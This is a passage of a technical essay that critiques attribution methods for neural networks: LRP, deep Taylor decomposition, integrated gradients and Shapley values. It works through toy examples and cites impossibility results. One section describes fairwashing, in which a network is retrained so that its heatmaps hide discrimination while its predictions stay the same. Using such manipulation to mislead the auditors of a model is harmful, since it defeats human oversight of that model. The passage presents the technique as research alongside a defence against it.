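The sharpest dispute about these targets concerns suppressor variables, inputs that say nothing about the label by themselves but help the model cancel noise in another input. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use an example with two inputs:

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The model should recover a signal from two inputs, where x1 is the signal plus independent noise and x2 is the noise alone. The best linear model is f = x1 − x2, which removes the noise completely. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, the output is 1, and gradient×input gives the map (4, −3). If the noise rises to 30, the map becomes (31, −30), while the output stays at 1.

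Kindermans and colleagues argue that the correct attribution is (1, 0), because only the signal contributes to the output and it is present only in x1. They split the map (4, −3) into parts from the signal, (1, 0), and the noise, (3, −3). The noise cancels when the model adds up its inputs, but it stays visible in the map, which lists each contribution separately. They say this is why LRP-0 maps look noisy. Both (4, −3) and (1, 0) sum to 1, so conservation cannot be used to choose between them.

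Their example also shows why the weights are a poor guide to where the signal is. If x2 contained twice the noise, the best weights would change from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5), even though the signal had not moved. If the signal became stronger, the weights would only need rescaling. The direction of the weights depends mostly on the noise the model has to cancel.

To find the signal, Kindermans and colleagues therefore turned to the data. For each neuron with output y, they computed a pattern, which has one entry for each input x_j:

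a_j = cov(x_j, y) / var(y)

This measures how much the input tends to change with the neuron's output across many images. In the example, a is (1, 0), because x2 does not vary with the output. PatternNet projects the signal back to the pixels by ordinary backpropagation with the patterns in place of the weights. PatternAttribution uses the products w_j·a_j instead, which gives the map (1, 0). For neurons with ReLUs, they estimated one pattern from the images that switch the neuron on and another from the rest.

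Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. For each neuron, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how well a linear predictor could still recover the neuron's output from what was left. A good estimate should leave little to recover. In the higher layers, the patterns did much better than the weight directions, which did not do much better than random directions. This suggests that cancelling noise is a large part of what neurons in real networks do. But the patterns had an advantage, because the researchers had derived them by minimising the same correlation that the test measured, although on different images.

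Haufe, whose earlier work on brain imaging supplied the formula for the pattern, has since turned the objection into a formal criterion with several colleagues. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call it the statistical association property. A method has it if

score of x_j indicates importance ⇒ x_j is statistically dependent on the label

They consider this necessary, though not sufficient, for most of what people want from explanations. LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual forms of the Shapley value all lack it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a version in which the two inputs have correlated but not identical noise. If c is the correlation and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise, the weights of the best classifier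 are in the ratio 1 to −c·s1/s2. With the paper's illustrative noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 gives weights of about 0.70 and −0.71, so the input that carries no information about the label gets the larger weight in absolute value.

The z+ rule ignores negative contributions, so it gives the suppressor x2 no relevance when the model subtracts it, but it can give x2 most of the relevance when the model adds it. For f = x1 − x2 at (4, 3), the rule gives (1, 0). In another example from Haufe and colleagues, x1 is the signal minus the noise, and the model adds the noise back through x2. With a signal of 4 and noise of 3, the inputs are 1 and 3. Both contributions are positive, so the z+ rule gives three quarters of the output to x2.

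Suppressors may be common in real data. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for this. A doctor who sees a high score for age might wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor. In photographs, lighting and weather could play the same role, and researchers have built image benchmarks around such cases. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), it is hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice, and the effect probably varies between fields.

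But the model does use x2, since raising x2 by 1 while holding x1 fixed lowers the output by 1. Under an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, if an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. With (4, 0) as the baseline and (4, 3) as the input, the output falls from 4 to 1, so x2 must receive a non-zero score. The statistical association property requires that score to be zero, so no method can satisfy both requirements on this model.

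Haufe and colleagues question what "using" a feature means here. If the noise itself changes, both inputs change together and the output stays the same. One side is considering a change to a number in the input, and the other a change to whatever in the world produced it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* also points out that x2 is independent of the label by itself but not once x1 is known, so in that sense it is informative. Someone who knows that x1 is 4 can work out the signal once they learn that x2 is 3.

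Whether x2 deserves a score can depend on the data as well as on the model and the input. Let x1 be a household's income, x2 its spending, and f = x1 − x2 its savings. The model and the input (4, 3) can be the same as before, but if income and spending vary independently, spending is informative about savings and deserves a score. A method that uses only the network and the input can't give x2 zero in the earlier case and a nonzero score in this one. PatternAttribution can, because it also uses the training data.

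If the question is what the network computes, a score of zero for x2 would be wrong because it would hide a subtraction the network performs. But (4, −3) is right only for a reader who knows that a score does not represent evidence about the label. A radiographer who sees a highlighted patch on an X-ray will probably take it as a sign of disease.

### Two networks with the same function

If a map describes the function a network computes, it should be the same for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues require this and call it implementation invariance, because training can reach different weights for the same function depending on where it starts, and they don't want that to change the attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that without the requirement, scores may carry information about the network's architecture.

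The z+ rule already gave different maps for two wirings of the two-pixel function, and a small addition to the original network shows how far this can go. Add two neurons, h3 and h4, that both compute ReLU(x1), and give them output weights of +1 and −1:

f = h1 − h2 + h3 − h4

The new neurons always cancel, so the logit is unchanged for every input. At (2, 1), though, the positive contributions to the logit are now 3 from h1 and 2 from h3. The z+ rule divides the relevance of 2 in that ratio, giving 1.2 to h1 and 0.8 to h3. Pixel x1 receives two thirds of h1's relevance and all of h3's, or 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and x2 receives the remaining 0.4. The map changes from (1.33, 0.67) to (1.6, 0.4).

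Larger output weights move the map further. With weights of +100 and −100, it is about (1.99, 0.01). If the added neurons compute ReLU(x2) instead, the map moves towards (0, 2). Neurons that have no effect on the output can therefore produce almost any division of the logit between the two pixels, and every one of these maps conserves relevance at every layer. LRP-0 is unaffected, because the relevance it sends through h3 and h4 cancels at the pixels. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as implementation-invariant for its standard rules. This is true of LRP-0 on networks without biases, where LRP-0 equals gradient×input, but this example shows that it is not true of the z+ rule.

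If the map should describe the computation, it is not a fault in itself that the maps differ, because the larger network reaches the same output through extra steps. Someone who planned to delete neurons would need to know about those steps, since deleting h4 alone would raise the logit from 2 to 4. But the z+ rule describes them incompletely. An accurate map of the larger network would show that x1 adds 2 through h3 and subtracts 2 through h4, whereas the z+ rule includes only the addition.

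### The same predictions with a different map

Implementation invariance applies to networks that agree on every possible input. In practice, people can only compare networks on images that they have, and Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, showed how much freedom this leaves. Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applications by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The weights show the discrimination plainly. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. If everyone pays 40 percent of their income in tax, the quantity

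0.4·income − taxes

is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it without changing a decision. Adding it 1,000 times changes the weights from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). For a man with an income of 1, in the units of the example, gradient×input used to be (0.9, 0.1, 0) and is now (0.9, 400.1, −400). Both maps sum to 1, but in the new one gender looks negligible beside the two financial inputs.

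The same trick works on images because realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids. If the data vary in only d independent directions out of D, training fixes the network's slopes in those d directions and leaves its slopes in the other directions free. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier and any target map, another classifier exists that agrees with the first on all the data but produces a map close to the target. After rescaling the scores, the mean squared difference between this map and the target is at most d/D. The proof covers the gradient, gradient×input and LRP-ε.

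They also did this in practice, training networks to match an original network's outputs while producing a map in the shape of the number 42, whatever the image showed. They used three collections of small pictures, of digits, clothing and everyday objects. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent, and the maps closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). A single manipulated network produced misleading maps for the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients, and the attack also worked on LRP maps that used the z+ rule.

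A manipulated network's map can still be correct about that network. The bank's map correctly describes its new function, since the new score would rise sharply if an applicant's income rose and their taxes did not, but the map is misleading because no such applicant exists.

As a defence, Anders and colleagues propose removing from the map everything that concerns unrealistic changes. They do this by projecting the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary. For the bank, this gives approximately (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both the honest and the manipulated model, so gender ranks first again. These directions are hard to find for real images. For digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues estimated them from each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. Images of everyday objects were too varied for that, so they trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the images,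 which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for large photographs. An attacker who knows about the projection can also target the projected maps directly, though with much less success. The projected map describes only how the function responds to realistic changes, not the whole function.

### Why there is no answer key

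These disputes cannot be settled by comparing each map with the correct one. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, call the evaluation of explanations "inherently circular" because judging a map requires knowing how the network works, which is what people use the map to find out. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in tests of faithfulness. If the judges understood the model, they would not need the explanation, so they can rate only its plausibility.

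In practice, this circularity makes it hard to tell whether the method or the network is responsible for an odd-looking map. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients highlighted the leaf as well as the insect. The network may have learned that these butterflies sit on leaves, or the method may have put the scores in the wrong place. The researchers report that they turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated a faulty network from a faulty method, or either from the effects of an altered image looking artificial.

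But even when every weight is known, as in the two-pixel network, someone still has to say what a score should mean. Haufe and colleagues' main complaint about the field is that researchers usually start from an algorithm and then present whatever it highlights as the important features, so the method defines the problem it solves. They want researchers to begin with what a particular user needs to know, state it formally, and only then design and test a method.

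Their examples show how different those needs are. A regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions. A physician may want to know whether a model relies on features without biological relevance. A developer may only want a list of the inputs the model uses, to drop the others. A suppressor belongs on the developer's list. For the regulator, it could reverse the conclusion, because a hiring model might put weight on a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence from another input.

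Jacovi and Goldberg also propose dropping the idea that an explanation is either faithful or not. Any explanation simple enough to read leaves something out, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. They suggest measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, and then deciding whether that is good enough for the purpose.

### Completeness as a score

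One such measure checks how closely the scores in a map sum to the change in output from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list it as an evaluation metric called "functional faithfulness", and note that methods built to satisfy completeness pass trivially. On the two-pixel network, LRP-0, the z+ rule and the Shapley value all score perfectly, as would a map that gave the whole logit to the top-left pixel of every image. Occlusion gives (1, 2) and fails, although both scores are measured effects of removing a single pixel. Completeness is still useful for catching software mistakes, such as an integrated gradients calculation with too few steps, but it cannot rank two methods that both guarantee it.

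Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity, a more demanding metric on the same list. It compares the change in output that a map predicts with the change that occurs, and averages the squared error over many alterations of the image. If the alterations set pixels to zero, the predicted change is the sum of those pixels' scores. Completeness tests this prediction for only one alteration, removing the whole image. The two-pixel network allows only three removals, and the table compares the maps on all of them.

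| Map | Removing x1 (true drop 1) | Removing x2 (true drop 2) | Removing both (true drop 2) | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z+ rule | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.63 |
| LRP-0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Lowest possible error | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0.11 |

The three maps with a perfect completeness score have very different errors. No map can have an error of zero, because the two separate effects, 1 and 2, do not add up to the joint effect, 2. The map with the lowest error, (0.67, 1.67), does not conserve the logit. Among the maps that do, the Shapley value's map has the lowest error.

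These rankings depend on the type of alteration. With very small changes instead of removals, the gradient predicts the output perfectly, and LRP-0, which matches gradient×input, ranks first. Nielsen and colleagues measure faithfulness with small changes. They add a faint copy of the map to the image and count the map as more faithful the more the network's accuracy drops. The plain gradient did best in their experiments, as they had expected. But a small step along the gradient changes the output fastest by definition, so the gradient has a built-in advantage on this measure, much as conserving methods have on completeness.

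## What conservation leaves undetermined

Conservation could still be one step in an argument that a map is faithful. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. The pixel scores sum to the logit.
2. Each neuron passes relevance to its inputs in shares that have a sound justification.
3. If all the shares are justified, so is the finished map.

Conservation establishes only claim 1. Deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind many LRP rules, is the main attempt to justify the shares and how they combine.

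### One equation for thousands of scores

For a 100-by-100 colour image, conservation is a single equation in 30,000 scores. It can be satisfied by choosing 29,999 scores at random and setting the last one to give the required total. In the two-pixel network, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and f = h1 − h2, the logit at (2, 1) is 2. The maps (0, 2), (1.33, 0.67), (1, 1) and (−98, 100) all satisfy conservation because their scores sum to 2.

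The uniform map (1, 1) uses nothing from the network except its logit. Dividing the logit by the number of pixels gives every photograph a flat grey map, and these maps differ only in shade.

Conservation at every layer doesn't exclude the uniform map either. Suppose h1 has a relevance of 3 and h2 has −1, as under LRP-0, and each neuron divides its relevance equally between the two pixels. Then h1 sends 1.5 to each pixel, h2 sends −0.5 to each, and both pixels end up with 1. Extra layers add more unknowns than equations. A neuron that takes input from a 3-by-3 window in 64 grids of the previous layer sends back 576 messages, one per input, and they have to satisfy only one equation.

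The uniform map fully satisfies conservation, although nobody recommends using it. Anything a better map shows about the network must therefore come from the rule that divides the relevance.

### Completeness or the local weights, but not both

If two images switch on the same neurons in a ReLU network, they lie in the same linear region, and the network applies the same weights and constant to both. One might also want them to get the same map. Srinivas and Fleuret call this property weak dependence on the input in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. The plain gradient has it, but they proved that no map can, in general, have both weak dependence and completeness.

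Their version of completeness is looser than the usual one. The scores need not sum to anything, as long as some fixed formula recovers the logit from the map and the image. The proof is short:

- Inside one region, the network computes f(x) = w·x + b. That takes D weights, one per pixel, and a constant, so D + 1 numbers in all.
- Under weak dependence, the map depends on those D + 1 numbers and nothing else. But the map has only D scores, so two different linear functions, (w, b) and (w′, b′), must share a map.
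- Under completeness, the formula must recover both w·x + b and w′·x + b′ from the same map and the same x, for every x in the region. Two linear functions that agree throughout a region are identical, which contradicts the previous step.

The counting assumes a reasonably smooth map. Without that assumption, someone could in principle interleave the digits of two numbers and store both in one score. In the smallest case, with one pixel x and the slope as its score, f = x and f = x + 5 get the same map, so no formula can recover both outputs from it.

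With a baseline, the argument applies to the image's region and the baseline's region together. Srinivas and Fleuret list two exceptions: an image in the same region as its baseline, and a network without biases, such as the two-pixel network, where the gradient and the image are enough to recover the logit. Real networks have plenty of biases. Many of these networks also rescale their neurons' outputs using averages recorded during training, which in effect adds more biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

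They illustrate the conflict with integrated gradients. The network below matches their example at the points they use:

f = x1 + 3·x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1)

If both pixels are above 1, this simplifies to 3·x1 + x2, so the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives (10, 6) at (4, 4), (4, 4) at (2, 2), and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), so the ranking of the pixels reverses within a single linear region. Srinivas and Fleuret find the scores at the two darker points counterintuitive, but they can be defended. On the path from black, x2 added three units of output per unit of brightness until it reached 1, and at (1.5, 1.5) it has contributed 3.5 of the 6 units. The scores measure how much each pixel contributed to the output along that path, while the gradient measures how the output would respond to a further small change in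 each pixel. One list of D numbers cannot in general represent both.

Srinivas and Fleuret solve this with a longer list that contains the gradient and their scores for the biases. In the example, the gradient is (3, 1) at all three points and the scores for the two biases are −2 and 2. These four numbers satisfy weak dependence and also recover the logit, which at (4, 4) is 3·4 + 1·4 − 2 + 2 = 16.

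The result is no longer a pixel map, however, and Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that combining the scores into a pixel map brings back the same impossibility. The best way to combine the scores depended on the test. Taking absolute values worked well when they removed pixels from photographs, but keeping the signs worked much better when they deleted pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3.

### Justifying the shares at one neuron

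*Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* treats a first-order Taylor expansion as the correct decomposition for a single neuron. Its method for larger networks is meant to stay as close to that expansion as possible.

Take a neuron h = ReLU(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b) that is currently on. Choose a root point x̃, an input at which the weighted sum has just fallen to zero. Between x̃ and x the neuron is linear, so

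h(x) = Σ_i w_i·(x_i − x̃_i)

Each term becomes the relevance of one input, and the terms sum to exactly h whichever root one chooses. They explain why the neuron's output is h and not zero by comparing the input with the chosen root.

To find a root, start at x and move in a straight line until the sum reaches zero. If the line's direction is v, so that x̃ = x − t·v for some number t, a little algebra gives

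R_i = (w_i·v_i / Σ_j w_j·v_j) · h

Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a direction. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives each of its rules this way, from a different root. The table applies four directions to h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) at (2, 1), where the output is 1.

| How the input changes | Root point | Relevance of (x1, x2) | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
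| Darken both pixels in proportion | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | LRP-0 |
| Darken x1 only | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | z+ rule |
| Take the shortest route | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | w² rule |
| Brighten x2 only | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | none in common use |

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) argues for the z+ rule on the grounds that its root has no negative values, and so is always a possible input to a ReLU layer, and that the relevance it assigns is never negative. These conditions are reasonable, but the z+ rule is not the only rule that meets them. For h2, every root (a, a) with a between 1 and 2 meets both and gives the relevance (2 − a, a − 1), so the unit of relevance can be divided between the two pixels in any proportion, from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

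In their 2022 critique of the theory, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to choose the roots. The original theory's main criterion was the range of the inputs, with the z+ rule for non-negative inputs and the w² rule for inputs of either sign. As the table shows, this criterion leaves many roots to choose from.

They also object to a condition meant to guarantee at least one root. The theory requires biases of zero or less, so that a black input always gives an output of zero. But a root can be useless for the expansion. The neuron ReLU(x − 1) outputs 2 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 0, but its slope at x = 0 is also 0, so an expansion around that point explains none of the 2 units. The only usable root is x = 1, the threshold above which the neuron's output becomes positive.

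### Combining the shares

At the top of the network, the quantity to expand is the logit. One layer down, it is a hidden neuron's relevance, which is harder to work with because it depends on the neurons beside and above it.

The two-pixel network shows the difficulty. For f = h1 − h2, the z+ rule lowers h1 until it equals h2, so the root is (h2, h2) and the relevance of h1 is h1 − h2 = 2. In terms of the pixels, that relevance is 2·x2, and expanding it around a black image gives the map (0, 2), the same as gradient×input.

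Yet the z+ rule gives (1.33, 0.67), because deep Taylor decomposition, in practice, assumes that a neuron's relevance is its output times a constant c, and expands that product instead of the actual relevance. This assumption lets the single-neuron rules apply unchanged at every layer, with no search for roots. Here c is 2/3, and expanding (2/3)·(x1 + x2) gives the z+ values. But c is not constant, since at (3, 1) the logit is still 2 while h1 has risen to 4, so c has fallen to 1/2. Sixt and Landgraf argue that a global constant cannot exist, and that a local one could be correct only if the root stays in the input's linear region.

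A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within a single linear region, where the slopes stay the same. Sixt and Landgraf proved that applying deep Taylor decomposition layer by layer doesn't enlarge the set of permissible roots, because a root at any layer must still lie in the linear region of all the layers above it. Part of the theory's appeal was that working layer by layer would allow nearby roots and produce attributions more stable than the gradient.

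What the theory then delivers depends on how the roots behave. Suppose first that they stay put when the image changes slightly. In that case Sixt and Landgraf proved that all the layers collapse into one step:

R_i(x) = R_i(x̃) + (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

This attribution is gradient×input, with the input measured from the reference point x̃ instead of from black. If x̃ is black and has no relevance of its own, the attribution is exactly gradient×input, and the layer-by-layer derivation adds nothing.

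If the roots vary with the image, the theory permits almost any attribution. Let the root for f = h1 − h2 be (s, s), where s may depend on the image. Then h1 receives h1 − s and h2 receives s − h2. Every formula for s in the table equals 1 at the image (2, 1), so in every row h1 receives 2, and h2 receives 0 and has nothing to pass on.

| Formula for s | Relevance of h1, as a function of the pixels | Map |
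| --- | --- | --- |
| h2 | 2·x2 | (0, 2) |
| h1/3 | (2/3)·(x1 + x2) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| (h1 − h2)/2 | x1 | (2, 0) |

All three derivations use the same root and assign the same relevance to the hidden neurons. They differ only in how the root would move if the image changed slightly, and this determines whether x1 receives none of the relevance or all of it. Other formulas for s can produce any other division of the 2 units of relevance. Sixt and Landgraf proved the general result for deep ReLU networks and concluded that a theory that can justify any explanation is insufficient.

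### Where the roots actually fall

Sixt and Landgraf also checked whether the standard rules pick permissible roots. They built a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten neurons, with a ReLU after each layer. It had random weights and zero or negative biases, as the theory requires. For 1,000 random inputs, they computed the root points explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. If the gradients differ, the two points lie in different linear regions, though equal gradients don't prove that they share one.

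Every root should have had the same gradient as the input, but no rule achieved this. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.7 percent of the roots did. In 13.85 percent of cases, the network's output was identical at the root and the input, so comparing the two points couldn't explain the output.

Sixt and Landgraf used an untrained network with ten inputs, which is very different from an image classifier, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for networks in use. They argue, correctly, that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also argue that larger networks should do worse because the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

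### The case for choosing rules by their results

LRP users can reply that they never needed the derivation to be exact. In their 2019 overview of LRP, Montavon and colleagues defend using different rules at different depths on practical grounds, such as suppressing spurious variations. For a new task, they advise inspecting the properties of the network's layers and asking the person who will read the map "what kind of explanation is most understandable for him".

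A good argument for this view is that the gradient of a deep network can change sharply between nearly identical images, so a map that is exactly right about the gradient may be useless. An engineer can smooth a noisy signal without a theorem that singles out one filter. On this view, researchers can use the Taylor expansion to find candidate rules and run experiments to choose which ones to keep.

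But this argument means giving up claim 2. Stability and readability are reasons to prefer one division of relevance to another, but they give no reason to think that the network divides its work that way. Readability is close to plausibility, which a map can have without being faithful. Experiments have not always supported the candidates either. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that the maps from most of the modified backpropagation methods they examined, including LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, do not depend on the parameters of the later layers. Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to repair the theory and suggested methods with simpler motivations, such as finding which information one can delete from an image without changing the output.

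### Whether further axioms help

Another way to remove the freedom that conservation leaves is to add requirements until only one method satisfies them all. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorems do this for integrated gradients, and game theorists have long had a similar result for the Shapley value. Uniqueness is an advantage because it stops people from adjusting a rule until they like the picture, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining method gives people the information they want.

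Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined what two popular requirements allow a user to infer. One is completeness. The other, which they call linearity, concerns models that are sums of separate functions of each pixel:

f(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

For such a model, each pixel must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known family of methods based on Shapley values, meet both requirements. Together, the requirements imply that pixel j's score must be f_j(x_j) minus the average of f_j over the baseline.

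That score contains no information about how f_j behaves near x_j. The table shows three networks that each take a single pixel as input, with a black baseline and x = 2.

| Network | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 2 | Slope at x = 2 | Complete score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 − x + 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The networks x and 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 1) have the same score, although brightening the pixel raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second. The networks x and 2 − x + 2·ReLU(x − 1) are identical for every x above 1, yet their scores are 2 and 0. It would be wrong to infer from the score of 0 that the pixel has no effect on the last network. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an example of this inference from a study of clinical trials, in which Shapley values close to zero were taken as a sign that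 an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result.

Their main theorem generalises the table. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a network has when one feature varies within some distance δ of its current value. For example, the output might rise or fall, or it might change or stay flat. The user sees only the attribution scores and decides by any rule, possibly with the help of a coin. Let specificity be the probability of a correct answer when the network has the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability when it has the second, each taken for the network on which the rule does worst. Then for every complete and linear method,

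specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip that ignores the scores achieves a sum of exactly 1.

The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight on values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes networks that follow either behaviour within that range and vary freely outside it, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy. Like the table, the proof keeps the network fixed near x and changes its values near the baseline until the score reaches the desired value.

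The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every network in a rich class. The scores may still be informative about a particular network, and some attribution methods may still succeed. On linear models, the same scores identify the behaviour correctly. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient is a perfect test of whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing even on this question.

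A worst case can be very rare, so the average case matters too. For the simple family f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a comes from a normal distribution, a complete and linear score can, under some conditions, have the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used 20 test examples per dataset to test whether attribution methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output responded unusually strongly to that feature. They found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10 percent of its range and recording the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient and other local methods could do better on tabular data, but none of the methods beat guessing on images.

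The image result is weak evidence against conservation, since the gradient also failed, and it does not conserve relevance. The test also used single pixels, ten per image, while people reading a heatmap normally care about regions. The theorem does extend to groups of features.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then measuring it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they cut the source tag out of the horse pictures.

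### Whether the theorem reaches LRP

The theorem as stated does not apply to LRP, but the reasons don't count much in LRP's favor. The z+ rule is not linear in the required sense. For f = x1 − x2 at (4, 3) with a black baseline, completeness and linearity together require the map (4, −3), but the z+ rule gives (1, 0). LRP-0 is complete on ReLU networks without biases, but that class of networks is not rich enough for the theorem. With one positive pixel and no biases, the output is a straight line through zero, so the bends in the table can't occur. Once a network has biases, LRP-0 assigns part of the logit to them and is no longer complete.

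The underlying problem does affect LRP. In a network with one pixel, any rule that passes the whole logit down must assign all of it to that pixel. At x = 2, such a rule gives the pixel a score of 2 for both x and 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 1), although the first output is rising and the second is falling. Gradient×input correctly distinguishes them, with scores of 2 and −2, because it leaves 4 units of the second logit with the bias instead of conserving the whole logit at the pixel.

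### Replies and related results

One response to the theorem is that its standard is too high for a short list of scores. An appendix to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a similar point, arguing that a linear summary can be expected to fail on highly nonlinear models and that failure on very simple ones is more troubling. *Sum-of-Parts* proves an impossibility result of its own and shows such a failure for functions with only one group of correlated features. The networks in the table above are simple too, though, with at most one bend each. The appendix also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

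The two-pixel network shows the benefit of scoring groups of pixels. For non-negative pixels, its logit equals x2 + min(x1, x2). If x2 and the pair each get a score of 1 and x1 alone gets 0, the scores sum to the logit of 2. If removing either pixel also removes the pair's score, the scores correctly predict a drop of 1 without x1, 2 without x2 and 2 without both. No map with one score per pixel could do this. But 30,000 inputs form too many groups to list, so someone has to choose which to score. *Sum-of-Parts* has the network learn the groups during training, which produces a new kind of model rather than an explanation of an existing one.

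*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of another across the data, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking here is one that places one feature above the other in every pair. For example, if x1 is twice x2 in every image, the models f = x1 and f = 2·x2 make the same predictions. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for the first model and x2 first for the second, but a stable ranking would have to be the same for both. The paper's proofs have been checked by computer in the language Lean.

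Neighbouring pixels are often nearly collinear, so the result matters to anyone who hopes a network's maps will stay the same after retraining. It matters less to someone explaining one particular network, who can do without stability across models.

### An irrelevant pixel with the larger Shapley value

Huang and Marques-Silva use logic to make a different argument against the Shapley value. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. They constructed Boolean functions, with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1, on which the Shapley value ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

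If the output can be any number, two black-or-white pixels, x1 and x2, are enough to produce the same effect. Let the output be 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, let the output be 4 if x2 = 0 and 0 if x2 = 1. In the image (1, 1), x2 is irrelevant because x1 = 1 alone guarantees the output of 1.

To compute Shapley values, let v(S) be the average output over all images that match this one on the pixels in S. With no pixels fixed, the average is (1 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 1.5. Fixing x1 gives 1, fixing x2 gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and fixing both gives 1. If x1 is fixed first, it changes the average by −0.5 and x2 then changes it by 0. If x2 is fixed first, it changes the average by −1 and x1 then changes it by 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. The whole difference from the average is assigned to x2, which has no influence here, and none to x1, which determines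 the output. A black baseline doesn't help, since it gives −1 to x1 and −2 to x2.

The repair keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the pixels in S guarantee the output and to 0 if they don't. x1 then adds 1 in either order and x2 adds 0, so the scores are 1 and 0. Efficiency still holds, but the scores sum to 1 and not to the change in the output. The repair is also very hard to compute for a photograph, because showing that some pixels guarantee an output means showing that every possible image containing them gives that output, including many images that look like nothing a camera could produce.

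One could defend the ordinary Shapley value because it explains why the output is 1 when the average is 1.5, and x2 does affect the output in the images that make up the average. The objection is to reading the score as a statement about this image.

### Training a network to have the right map

Since the rules leave so much open, one could try to choose the map in advance and train the network to produce it. Hobson tried this in the blog series that proves LRP-0 equal to gradient×input. The motivation was an old story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell dogs from wolves by the grass or snow in the picture. The relevance calculation is differentiable, so if someone marks the animal's position in every training image, training can adjust the weights to move relevance into the marked region as well as to get the labels right. Hobson hoped that the trained network would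 need no markings and would recognise a wolf on grass even if no training image had shown one.

It didn't work. On a smaller problem of the same kind, based on handwritten digits, Hobson reported that the network was "rampantly goodhearting the relevancy metric", a reference to Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The network did well on the relevance measure without acquiring the intended behaviour. This is an anecdote about a side project, without measurements, but the result is plausible.

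Let a be the brightness of the animal, which is 1 for dogs and wolves alike, and let g be the brightness of the background, 0 for dark grass and 1 for snow. Let the logit for "dog" be

f = ReLU(a − 2·g)

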